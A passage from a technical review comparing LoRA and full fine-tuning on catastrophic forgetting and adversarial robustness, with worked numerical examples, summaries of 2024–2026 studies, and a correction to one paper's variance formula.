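Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tried both ways of carrying an adapter forward. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, on 100 small tasks in a row. Each task had 50 or 100 questions with answers to memorise. One dataset required the model to match random strings of characters, another contained invented facts, and the third contained real facts that the model had failed to produce beforehand. The adapters had rank 32 and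 the default start.

Right after each task, the model could answer nearly all of that task's questions. After all 100 tasks, the version that kept training a single adapter answered between 1.0% and 1.4% of all the questions, depending on the dataset. The most recent task accounts for about one percentage point of that, so this version could answer almost no questions from earlier tasks. The version that used merging and a fresh adapter for every task answered 1.7% to 4.0%.

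Most of the forgetting under the single adapter happened quickly. Recall of a task was below half after one further task on the random strings and the invented facts, and after two on the real facts. A two-stage experiment like that of Turbal and colleagues is therefore long enough for such forgetting to occur. But memorising unrelated answers is a severe test. The three datasets Turbal and colleagues used all involve spotting biased text, so the target stage would probably have preserved more of what the first stage taught.

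### Which knowledge could have mattered?

A transfer model could hardly have become easier to attack than its baseline by forgetting what it learned in the first stage, since the baseline never learned it. If the target stage had erased that learning and changed nothing else, the transfer model would have ended up roughly level with the baseline. Forgetting could explain a rise in ASR only if the extra stage damaged abilities from pretraining, which both models started with.

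A new, randomly initialised adapter holds none of the pretrained model's abilities, which come from the base weights. The network can still lose them during training because its outputs depend on the base weights and the adapter together. PiSSA instead initialises the adapter with the strongest part of each pretrained matrix, moving that part out of the base weights. Before training, networks with either kind of adapter compute exactly the same outputs as the pretrained model, so they have the same abilities to lose regardless of how much the adapter itself holds.

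### How behaviour changes when weights do not

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how a network can lose an old answer without any change to its base weights. Let W0 be the identity matrix, so the layer passes its input on unchanged. Add a rank-1 adapter with s = 1 and A = (0.6, 0.8). While B is zero, nothing changes. Now suppose that training on a new task moves B to (−1, 0)ᵀ and leaves A where it was. The adapter then adds

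BA = [−0.6 −0.8; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The sum of base weights and adapter is

W0 + BA = [0.4 −0.8; 0 1]

Suppose also that the old task used a head that computes the score 2h1 + h2 from the layer's two outputs and answers yes if the score is positive. That head stays the same throughout. The table shows what happens to two inputs from the old task. The correct answer for both is yes.

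| Old input | Ax | Output before | Output after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 1) | 1 | −0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |

The answer for (0, 1) flips from yes to no, although W0 and the old head are unchanged. The answer for (0.8, −0.6) stays the same because A maps that input to zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output. A rank-1 adapter can even erase a feature that the frozen weights compute, as it would with A = (1, 0) and the same B. The first row of the sum would then be all zeros, and the layer's output would no longer contain the first input.

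The same example shows that losing an answer is separate from becoming easier to attack. Before training, the score was 2x1 + x2, which changes by at most √5 per unit of distance. It was 1 at (0.8, −0.6) and the answer flips at 0, so an attacker had to move the input by at least about 0.45. After training, the score is 0.8x1 − 0.6x2, which is still 1 at that point but changes by at most 1 per unit, so the attacker has to move the input by a full unit. The adapter left the base weights unchanged, but it destroyed one old answer and made another about twice as hard to flip, though a different B could just as well have made it easier.

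In a real network, an adapter leaves few inputs to its layer completely unaffected. At rank 8 in a BERT-base layer, A maps a 760-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional input space to zero, but nearly every input has some component outside that subspace. How much the resulting change matters depends on the size of B and on what later layers do with it. When many layers have adapters, changes in earlier layers also alter the inputs to later adapters.

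A random A also does nothing to avoid interfering with old tasks, because it is drawn without regard to them. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) examines this in a simplified setting by adding an adapter to a small network that has already learned one task. The adapter contributes nothing when training switches to the second task. In one regime, the random A then acts as a fixed random projection of the input, and training on the second task causes catastrophic forgetting of the first. When B was random and A was zero instead, the outcome varied a lot between random seeds.

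Choosing A deliberately does not help much either, at least in the one version that Zhang and colleagues tried. They recorded the average input to each adapted layer for every finished task, then initialised each new A to map those averages to zero, much as A maps (0.8, −0.6) to zero above. After 100 tasks, the model answered 1.6% to 4.4% of the questions, about the same as with merging and a random A. The benefit may have been so small because training can change A so that it no longer maps the averages to zero, and because an average carries little information about individual inputs.

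### The size of the adapter

In the example, a smaller adapter would not have changed the old answer for (0, 1). With B at half the size, (−0.5, 0)ᵀ, the output is (−0.4, 1) and the score is 0.2, which is still a yes. An old answer changes only when the adapter's contribution is big enough to push the input across a decision boundary.

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) develops a theory of this. It keeps the pretrained weights frozen and defines forgetting as lost margin on the pretraining data. The margin is how far an answer is on the right side of the boundary; for (0, 1) it fell from 1 to −0.6. The theory covers training with a regularisation penalty, which discourages large adapters. Weakening the penalty increases the margin on the new task, but it also makes the adapter larger relative to the pretrained weights and increases forgetting. The paper measures size by the Frobenius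 norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example above, the norm is 1 for the adapter and about 1.41 for W0, so this adapter is very large relative to the pretrained weights.

Whether the adapter once held old knowledge is not a factor in the theory. Two adapters that both started with none of that knowledge can cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on how far training has moved them.

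Experiments with ready-made adapters are consistent with this. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four publicly available adapters into Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated the chat model's own abilities as the first task in the sequence and measured how merging affected them. Simple merging lowered scores by 10.5 percentage points on GSM8K maths problems and 18.3 points on HumanEval programming problems. Task Arithmetic, which scales the adapters before adding them, kept scores within a standard error of the unmerged model's when the scaling factor was 0.5.

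The merge damaged abilities that came from the chat model, so the loss did not depend on the adapters having held them. Addition alone lowered the scores, without any further training of the merged model, and a smaller addition largely avoided the drop.

### Forgetting with every earlier weight intact

Merging changes the stored base weights, so it leaves open whether a model can forget a lot when every old weight is still in place and in use. Zhang and colleagues also tested O-LoRA, a method that comes close to ruling out overwriting. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and freezes it when the task ends, so later training changes neither the base weights nor any earlier adapter. The model runs with all of the adapters added together, and training penalises overlap between the new adapter's A matrix and the earlier ones.

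The model still forgot most of what it had learned. After 100 tasks it answered 1.8% of the questions about random strings, 5.5% of those about invented facts and 13.9% of those about real ones. It did better than a single continually trained adapter, but far worse than right after each task, when its recall was nearly perfect. The later adapters added enough to the layers' outputs to outweigh what the earlier ones contributed.

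Abilities from pretraining suffered too. Zhang and colleagues tested general ability on four benchmarks of mathematics and knowledge. For this test they combined O-LoRA with other techniques for reducing forgetting. Although the base weights were unchanged, the average score fell from 69.4% for the original model to 26.8% after training on the invented facts and 28.8% after training on the real ones.

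Part of such a drop could come from the format of the answers. A model that has spent 100 tasks producing short answers in one format may fail a maths test because it no longer writes out a solution. After training on the random strings, the model answered some maths problems by repeating fragments of the training format. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by reading the probability of each answer letter instead of having the model write anything. After the random strings, accuracy was still close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the format doesn't explain the whole drop.

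These conditions are extreme, with 100 tasks, ten passes over each, and a fairly high learning rate of 0.0005. The results show that freezing a model's original weights does not guarantee that its behaviour is preserved. They do not show how much a model forgets after one ordinary round of LoRA training, or whether full fine-tuning would have been worse.

### What survives of the argument

With the default initialisation, LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged unless the adapter is merged, so removing an unmerged adapter restores the pretrained network exactly. After a merge, the original weights can still be recovered, up to rounding error, by subtracting the adapter's update, provided A and B were saved. Full fine-tuning can be undone only with a saved copy of the original weights. For a classifier, recovering an old task also requires that task's head.

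The rank limit is a second guarantee, and it holds however many tasks a single adapter is trained on. Merging weakens it, because each merged adapter can add as many as r new directions to the weight change. At rank 8 in a layer of width 768, 96 merges could in principle produce a change of full rank, which full fine-tuning allows from the start. The rank limit does not keep the change small, however, because B can grow without limit.

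Neither guarantee protects the model while the adapter is active. Someone who attacks a deployed model attacks the base weights and the adapter together, so leaving the base weights unchanged doesn't make the model's answers any harder to change. Removing the adapter would restore the old behaviour, including whatever robustness the old model had, but it would also remove the new skill. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish being able to recover the original model from keeping its abilities while the learned updates are active.

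A system can have both if it stores a separate adapter for every task and picks one for each input. Taetz, Bleser-Taetz and da Silva (2026), in *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents*, compared this with continued training and with merging. The language model Gemma-2-2B learned five groups of human movements, such as running, walking and jumping, one after another. It had to caption recorded movements and generate movements from captions. They measured the average change in accuracy on the earlier groups by the end.

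| Treatment of the adapter | Movement from text | Text from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training one adapter | −5.18 | −8.15 |
| Train a new adapter for each group, then merge it | −6.00 | −9.04 |
| Store all adapters and choose one per input | +0.07 | −0.32 |

The numbers are percentage points of accuracy in predicting the next unit of text or movement. The two lower rows include a penalty on overlap between adapters, like the one in O-LoRA. Merging did no better than continued training, even though every new adapter started empty. Storing the adapters separately removed nearly all the forgetting.

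Even so, the stored weights helped only when the right adapter was chosen. Taetz and colleagues used small auxiliary networks to choose an adapter for each input, and the choice was right about three-quarters of the time. When they dropped the penalty on overlap, accuracy at generating movements from text fell by 4.42 points on the earlier groups, almost as much as with a single adapter. The older adapters had not been retrained, so the loss must have come from inputs sent to the wrong adapter.

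## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

The usual answer is yes, and it comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests outside both subjects, with higher accuracy meaning that the model kept more of its earlier ability. The tests were HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

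| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, questions and answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Maths, questions and answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA forgot clearly less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but at rank 256 it forgot almost as much after training on maths. Forgetting generally increased with rank and with longer training.

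### Less forgetting or less learning?

LoRA might forget less only because it learns less, since a model that changes very little will also forget very little. In the code run on 20 billion tokens, LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% on HumanEval's programming problems, and full fine-tuning scored 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens. The 0.617 and 0.545 in the table therefore come from models that had learned different amounts.

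Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against performance on the new task at each stage of training. LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code. When trained on coding questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less. On maths questions, the trade-off was better with full fine-tuning.

Those curves vary the length of training but use one learning rate per method, the one that worked best on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also varied the learning rate. They pretrained a small GPT-2, fine-tuned it, and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on the pretraining text. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as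 pretraining. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

They found the same on Llama-2-7B, but they trained that model only on maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning to be the better choice. LoRA's advantage on code at that scale has not been tested in the same way.

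### The same accuracy with different weights

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, later revised for NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues addressed the objection by comparing models that had learned the new task equally well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, both fully and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, and measured how well it could still predict words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

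LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on most tasks. But on WinoGrande, used here as a training task, full fine-tuning reached 65.8% and LoRA between 62.1% and 65.5%, depending on rank. Full fine-tuning used only one learning rate, 0.00001, so Liu and colleagues' objection still applies. A lower rate might have reached similar accuracy with less forgetting.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found a more surprising difference in the weights. They split each matrix into rank-1 pieces by singular value decomposition, as PiSSA does. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the output directions of the strongest fine-tuned pieces with all those of the pretrained matrix. Nearly every strong direction closely matched a pretrained one after full fine-tuning, but LoRA produced some that matched none, which they called intruder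 dimensions.

A direction can resemble none of the old ones, even though they together span the whole space, because it can have a small component along each of them. In n dimensions, its largest cosine with any of them can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.036 in 768.

A small calculation shows how LoRA can produce one. It starts with a symmetric 100 by 100 matrix whose pieces have strengths 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. It then adds a rank-1 piece that points equally along all 100 original directions, so its cosine with each is 0.1. The table gives the strongest piece of the sum.

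| Strength of the added piece | Strength of the strongest piece in the sum | Its largest cosine with an old direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 0.12 |

When the added piece has strength 0.1, the strongest direction is still essentially the original one. At 0.3, the added piece is less than a third as strong as the strongest original piece, yet the strongest direction no longer closely resembles any original direction. A rank-8 adapter has to put its whole change into eight such pieces, while full fine-tuning can spread a change of the same size over hundreds, each too weak to displace an original direction.

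### What happens when the intruders shrink

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting or merely accompany it, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength after training. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, and rescaled it by a factor λ:

W = W0 + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder, from no change at λ = 1 to complete removal at λ = 0. In a rank-8 RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by a third and left accuracy on the new task unchanged. In Llama-2-7B trained on maths at rank 256, λ = 0.3 also reduced forgetting by a third, and accuracy fell by 0.1%. In a control test, shrinking pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

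The intervention worked less well in other settings. At rank 16 on the same maths data, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 46.5% but also reduced accuracy by 15%. In a rank-64 model trained on code, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by only 4.3%. The largest reduction in any reported setting was 52%. Intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting under LoRA, but shrinking the strongest one in each matrix leaves roughly half or more of it.

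### When LoRA forgets more

Shuttleworth and colleagues then trained rank-8 RoBERTa models on MNLI at several learning rates. The models ended with similar accuracy, but higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. With the scaling factor α fixed at 8, LoRA reached the same accuracy as with α = 2r but forgot much more.

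LoRA also did worse when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. Before testing an old task, they retrained its classification head, so the scores reflect what the rest of the network had retained. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster under LoRA at every rank than under full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. A low rank concentrates each task's change in a few directions, which appears to do harm as the changes accumulate.

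### A threshold in the size of the update

In the 100 by 100 example, the intruder appears between strengths 0.1 and 0.3. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula that estimates this critical strength for a real layer from the singular values of W0 alone. It assumes the adapter's strongest piece points in a random direction relative to the old pieces. They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models by multiplying each trained update by a range of factors and recording when the first intruder appeared. The estimate was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Trained adapters usually produced intruders at somewhat lower strengths than the formula predicts.

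With rank-256 adapters trained by the same recipe, 91% of the adapted layers in Mistral-7B contained intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. Full fine-tuning spread the change over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and the strongest new component typically had less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder.

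As adapter strength increased, forgetting began soon after intruders appeared. Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. For a Llama-3.1-8B adapter trained on maths, perplexity was 6.3 at half the trained strength, 7.2 at full strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. Across 16 adapters, perplexity typically passed 1.5 times its original value at 1.4 times the strength at which half the layers had intruders.

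The total size of an update does not explain all of this. When Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of the Mistral update and applied it only to layers past their threshold, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An equal total change to the remaining layers raised it to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two groups of layers by a factor of only about 1.5, so the large contrast may be specific to Mistral.

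Halving the learning rate prevented most of the damage to Mistral. The share of layers past the threshold fell from 91% to 27%, and the rise in perplexity fell from 4.71 to 1.12, with no loss of accuracy on the new task. Halving the rate made little difference for Qwen, which was already well below its threshold.

### A threshold in depth

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) also found thresholds, using a different method, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. They studied a simplified transformer in which every layer has the same single attention head. Each token is a point on a sphere, each layer moves it a little, and attention pulls the points towards one another until they form clusters. "Mean-field" means describing the points by their overall distribution instead of following each one. Koubbi and colleagues treat movement of the clusters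 away from their original positions as a stand-in for forgetting.

Suppose that LoRA adds an independent random change of size η to each of L layers. Each layer moves a token by only 1/L of its full effect, and random contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows with √L instead of L. The total displacement is then about

√L × η/L = η/√L

In a deep network, the displacement vanishes if η is much smaller than √L, so the tokens stay near their original cluster, but it persists once η is comparable to √L. When the change is the same in every layer, its effects don't cancel across layers. Tokens can then follow the original path for many layers and leave it only beyond a critical depth, because each layer amplifies the differences from the one before.

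Koubbi and colleagues checked both ideas on Qwen3-0.6B. When they added random low-rank matrices, the model's loss on ordinary text stayed almost unchanged until the matrices reached a certain size, then rose sharply. That size was the same for every rank from 4 to 256. With trained adapters, rank mattered, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that training steers the update towards directions that matter to the pretrained model. They also tracked the first layer where the adapted model's internal values differed from the original's by more than 20%. During training, it moved from about layer 28, the last, to about layer 16.

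The analysis does not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and a change in internal values does not necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. The analysis is useful here because it explains why forgetting can seem absent for much of a training run and then appear quickly.

### How much forgetting was there to prevent?

Models trained with LoRA can still forget. To reduce this, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, added a penalty to LoRA training and tested it on Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, they ran a small sample of general questions through the model and estimated how sharply its loss on them would rise if each adapter weight moved. They based the estimate on squared gradients, a simple form of Laplace approximation. During training, the penalty held the sensitive weights near their starting values and left the others fairly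 free to change.

After training on GSM8K maths problems at rank 16, plain LoRA scored 60.9% on the three tests that Biderman and colleagues had used. Adding the penalty raised this to 64.9%, while maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 24.0%. The 4-point gain is well above the variation between the three random seeds. A cruder penalty, which discouraged all movement equally, gave a slightly higher score (65.7%) but lowered maths accuracy to 18.4%. Plain LoRA therefore lost at least 4 points that the model could have kept with little loss of maths accuracy.

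At LoRA's default initialisation, A has no gradient, so the simple squared-gradient estimate of sensitivity is nonzero only for B. The entries of B hold no knowledge, yet changing some of them would harm the model's old abilities far more than changing others.

### Comparisons from 2026

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) made the most systematic recent comparison, in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four companies' data, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. They measured forgetting in models of up to 8 billion parameters with IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on customer-support data reduced this to 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight.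 Across the tasks, LoRA lowered scores by similar amounts, so it gave no clear protection against forgetting when it learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

Other studies reach different conclusions about which method forgets less. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, trained CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text, on satellite photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy on everyday objects it kept. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers BERT trained on several language tasks in a row. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) counts the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gained and lost when trained for various question sets, including a medical one. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5 models trained on clinical guidelines and tested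 on unrelated material.

| Model and new material | New task, full fine-tuning | New task, LoRA | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, satellite photographs | 97.2% correct | 95.2% correct | kept 41.2% | kept 86.4% |
| BERT-base, tasks in sequence | 64.5% at the end | 59.5% at the end | lost 19.9 points | lost 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medical questions | gained 191 answers | gained 193 answers | lost 264 answers | lost 286 answers |
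| Qwen2.5, clinical guidelines | better | worse | lost 1.9 points | lost 6.0 points |

In the BERT result, LoRA clearly learned less. Full fine-tuning lost about 20 points on the earlier tasks and still finished 5 points ahead of LoRA on average, so it must have learned those tasks much better in the first place.

The CLIP result is harder to dismiss because the two methods reached almost the same accuracy on a set of texture images (71.8% and 71.2%), yet full fine-tuning kept only 21.4% of the old ability and LoRA kept 85.0%. On the satellite photographs, lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning did not close the gap; at the lowest of four rates it still kept only 55.0%. But Xia also halved the change that full fine-tuning had made to the weights, by averaging them equally with the original ones after training. Over three runs, this raised the share kept from 43.9% to 90.8%, with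 94.5% accuracy on the photographs, which is about as good a compromise as LoRA's.

Among the language models, LoRA does not consistently forget less than full fine-tuning. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model lost more of its programming skill under rank-8 LoRA than under full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA forgot the most, after the researchers' selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

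### Does it matter that the adapter started empty?

Turbal and colleagues' argument from random initialisation implies that LoRA should forget little, because the adapter starts with nothing in it. Further tests by Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that the adapter's starting contents are not what matters. Changing its random seed did not change the pattern of intruder dimensions, and PiSSA, whose adapter starts with pretrained knowledge, produced intruders much like those of default LoRA. The intruders were sharply reduced when A was frozen at a random start with all its singular values equal to 1 and only B was trained, which restricts how the update can grow.

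A model can therefore forget a great deal even if its adapter was randomly initialised and had no pretrained knowledge to lose. LoRA may still have limited forgetting in Turbal and colleagues' experiment, as it did for CLIP. That would depend on how large and how concentrated the trained updates became, which nobody can infer from the method alone.

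## Which method leaves the same model more robust after ordinary fine-tuning?

Neither method is consistently more robust. On images, LoRA is slightly more robust than full fine-tuning by one measure. On text, full fine-tuning was more robust in one study and tied with LoRA in another. Turbal and colleagues' study can't settle the question because they didn't train any model with both methods. A fairer comparison requires fine-tuning the same pretrained model with each method on the same unaltered data, then attacking both resulting models.

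### One vision transformer, trained seven ways

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They fine-tuned ViT-Base, a transformer that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words, on five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Including a sixth dataset for natural shifts, they produced 231 models.

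The comparison covered full fine-tuning, LoRA applied to all four attention matrices in each layer, and five lighter methods. Linear probing trains only the classification head. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs. IA³ learns factors that scale some of the network's internal values. Bottleneck modules are small extra networks inserted between existing layers, and Compacter is a compressed version of them. Most papers call these modules adapters, but "bottleneck modules" avoids confusion with LoRA's A and B.

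Most studies attack only the finished model. Li and colleagues attacked theirs throughout training, using PGD with a limit of one brightness level per pixel. They ran the attack every 50 steps up to step 700, every 1,000 up to step 3,000 and every 6,000 after that.

On Caltech-256, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps with full fine-tuning, LoRA, BitFit and bottleneck modules. Robust accuracy under PGD attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then dropped steadily to about 10% by the end of training. It fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and bottleneck modules than with full fine-tuning or BitFit.

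Li and colleagues think that a model first learns to use its pretrained features, which improves both kinds of accuracy. Later, they think, it learns non-robust features, which predict the label but which a tiny change to the image can reverse. They did not measure which features the models relied on, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a model learns particular features.

### The area under the frontier

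To compare whole training runs, Li and colleagues plotted every checkpoint (a saved state of the model) by its accuracy and robust accuracy. They discarded any checkpoint that another one beat on both measures. The remaining checkpoints form a Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the run's score. Here is an invented run with four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the frontier? |
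|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 25% | yes |
| 2 | 85% | 20% | yes |
| 3 | 82% | 15% | no, checkpoint 2 is better on both |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | yes |

With robust accuracy on the horizontal axis and the points joined by steps, the area is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.215. If training continues until accuracy is 91% and robust accuracy is only 2%, the new checkpoint adds just 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the area. The score therefore depends on the best checkpoints in a run and hardly at all on how fragile the model is at the end.

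These are the areas Li and colleagues measured, with the share of parameters that each method trains.

| Method | Share trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Bottleneck modules | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
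| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LoRA beats full fine-tuning by 0.01 to 0.03 on four datasets and loses by 0.03 on Caltech-256. Averaged over all five, the area is 0.124 for LoRA and 0.110 for full fine-tuning. The areas have only two decimals and no error bars, so the 0.01 difference on Stanford Dogs may mean nothing.

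BitFit (0.172 on average) and Compacter (0.146) did better than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters does not consistently make a model more robust, though, since linear probing trains the fewest of all and has the lowest average. Bottleneck modules, at 0.100, also did worse than full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues seem to have swapped two percentages in their abstract. They put Compacter 57.5% above the average method on Caltech-256, but the areas they report put it 24% above on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above on Stanford Dogs.

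Simple methods such as BitFit were found to reach higher peaks of robustness but lose it faster. BitFit's large area is therefore useful mainly to someone who tracks robust accuracy during training and stops near the peak.

### Does the rank matter?

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested only finished models. They varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20, changed the size of the bottleneck modules, and moved the trainable parameters between the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Neither the number of trained parameters nor their location consistently predicted robustness. Robust accuracy was low in all the models and differed little between them. This experiment did not include full fine-tuning, but on Caltech-256 both fully fine-tuned and LoRA models ended near 10%.

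Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, did find some effect of rank. They trained a similar vision transformer on 19 image tasks, with 1,000 training images each, and applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices. Between rank 4 and rank 64, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.6% while robust accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.6%, so the ASR fell from about 55% to 49%. But robust accuracy showed no trend across ranks 4, 8 and 16, where it was 30.8%, 32.0% and 29.3%. The two studies are compatible if rank matters only above the range that Li and colleagues tried, though a single series of five ranks is weak evidence for that.

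### Natural shifts favour full fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' sixth dataset, DomainNet, has pictures of the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. They trained on one style and tested on the other five. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on the unfamiliar styles, averaging 73% across the six training styles, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. The other methods were fairly close to one another.

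A practitioner who cares mostly about unusual photographs could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who expects an attacker. The first could also train for longer, because only resistance to PGD attacks falls sharply as training continues.

### An error in the explanation

Li and colleagues also give a small mathematical model to explain why the number of trained weights should matter. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one robust feature and d non-robust ones. Each non-robust feature equals ηy plus random noise with variance 1, so η measures how well that feature predicts the label.

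The pretrained classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of 1/d, adds them up and answers with the sign of the total. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to the weights of k features, and full fine-tuning does this to all of them, so k = d. For the classifier to be right 99% of the time, the average total has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Li and colleagues derive this condition:

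η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k)

By this formula, a fully fine-tuned model can reach 99% accuracy with weaker features than a lightly tuned one. An attacker can reverse weak features with smaller changes, so Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning makes the model more vulnerable.

Full fine-tuning in this model only doubles every weight, which doubles the total without changing its sign. The classifier therefore gives every possible input, altered or not, the same answer as before fine-tuning, so the condition at k = d must be the same as at k = 0, which is 2.33/√d.

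The mistake is in the variance. A feature with weight 2/d contributes (2/d)² = 4/d² to the variance of the total, where Li and colleagues count 2/d². The k updated features contribute 4k/d² and the other d − k contribute (d − k)/d², which makes (d + 3k)/d². The average total, (d + k)η/d, is correct in the paper. The condition becomes:

η ≥ 2.33 √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

The table compares the two formulas for d = 100.

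| Updated features, k | Smallest η, published formula | Smallest η, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| 33 | 0.202 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

The corrected value peaks when a third of the features are updated, at only 6% above its starting value. If LoRA's 1.19% of parameters corresponds to 1.19% of the features, the difference from full fine-tuning is 0.6%. The model therefore gives almost no reason to expect either method to be more robust.

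The dependence on d, the number of features, still holds. With 10,000 features instead of 100, each can be ten times weaker, so a task that relies on many weak features should produce a more fragile classifier. This fits the finding that robustness fell more steeply on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets than on the two CIFAR datasets, if those tasks do rely on more features.

Later training may also shift a network towards non-robust features, but the evidence for this has to come from the measured rise and fall in robustness. The mathematical model can't represent such a shift, because its robust feature has a weight of zero both before and after fine-tuning.

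### A theory that predicts the opposite

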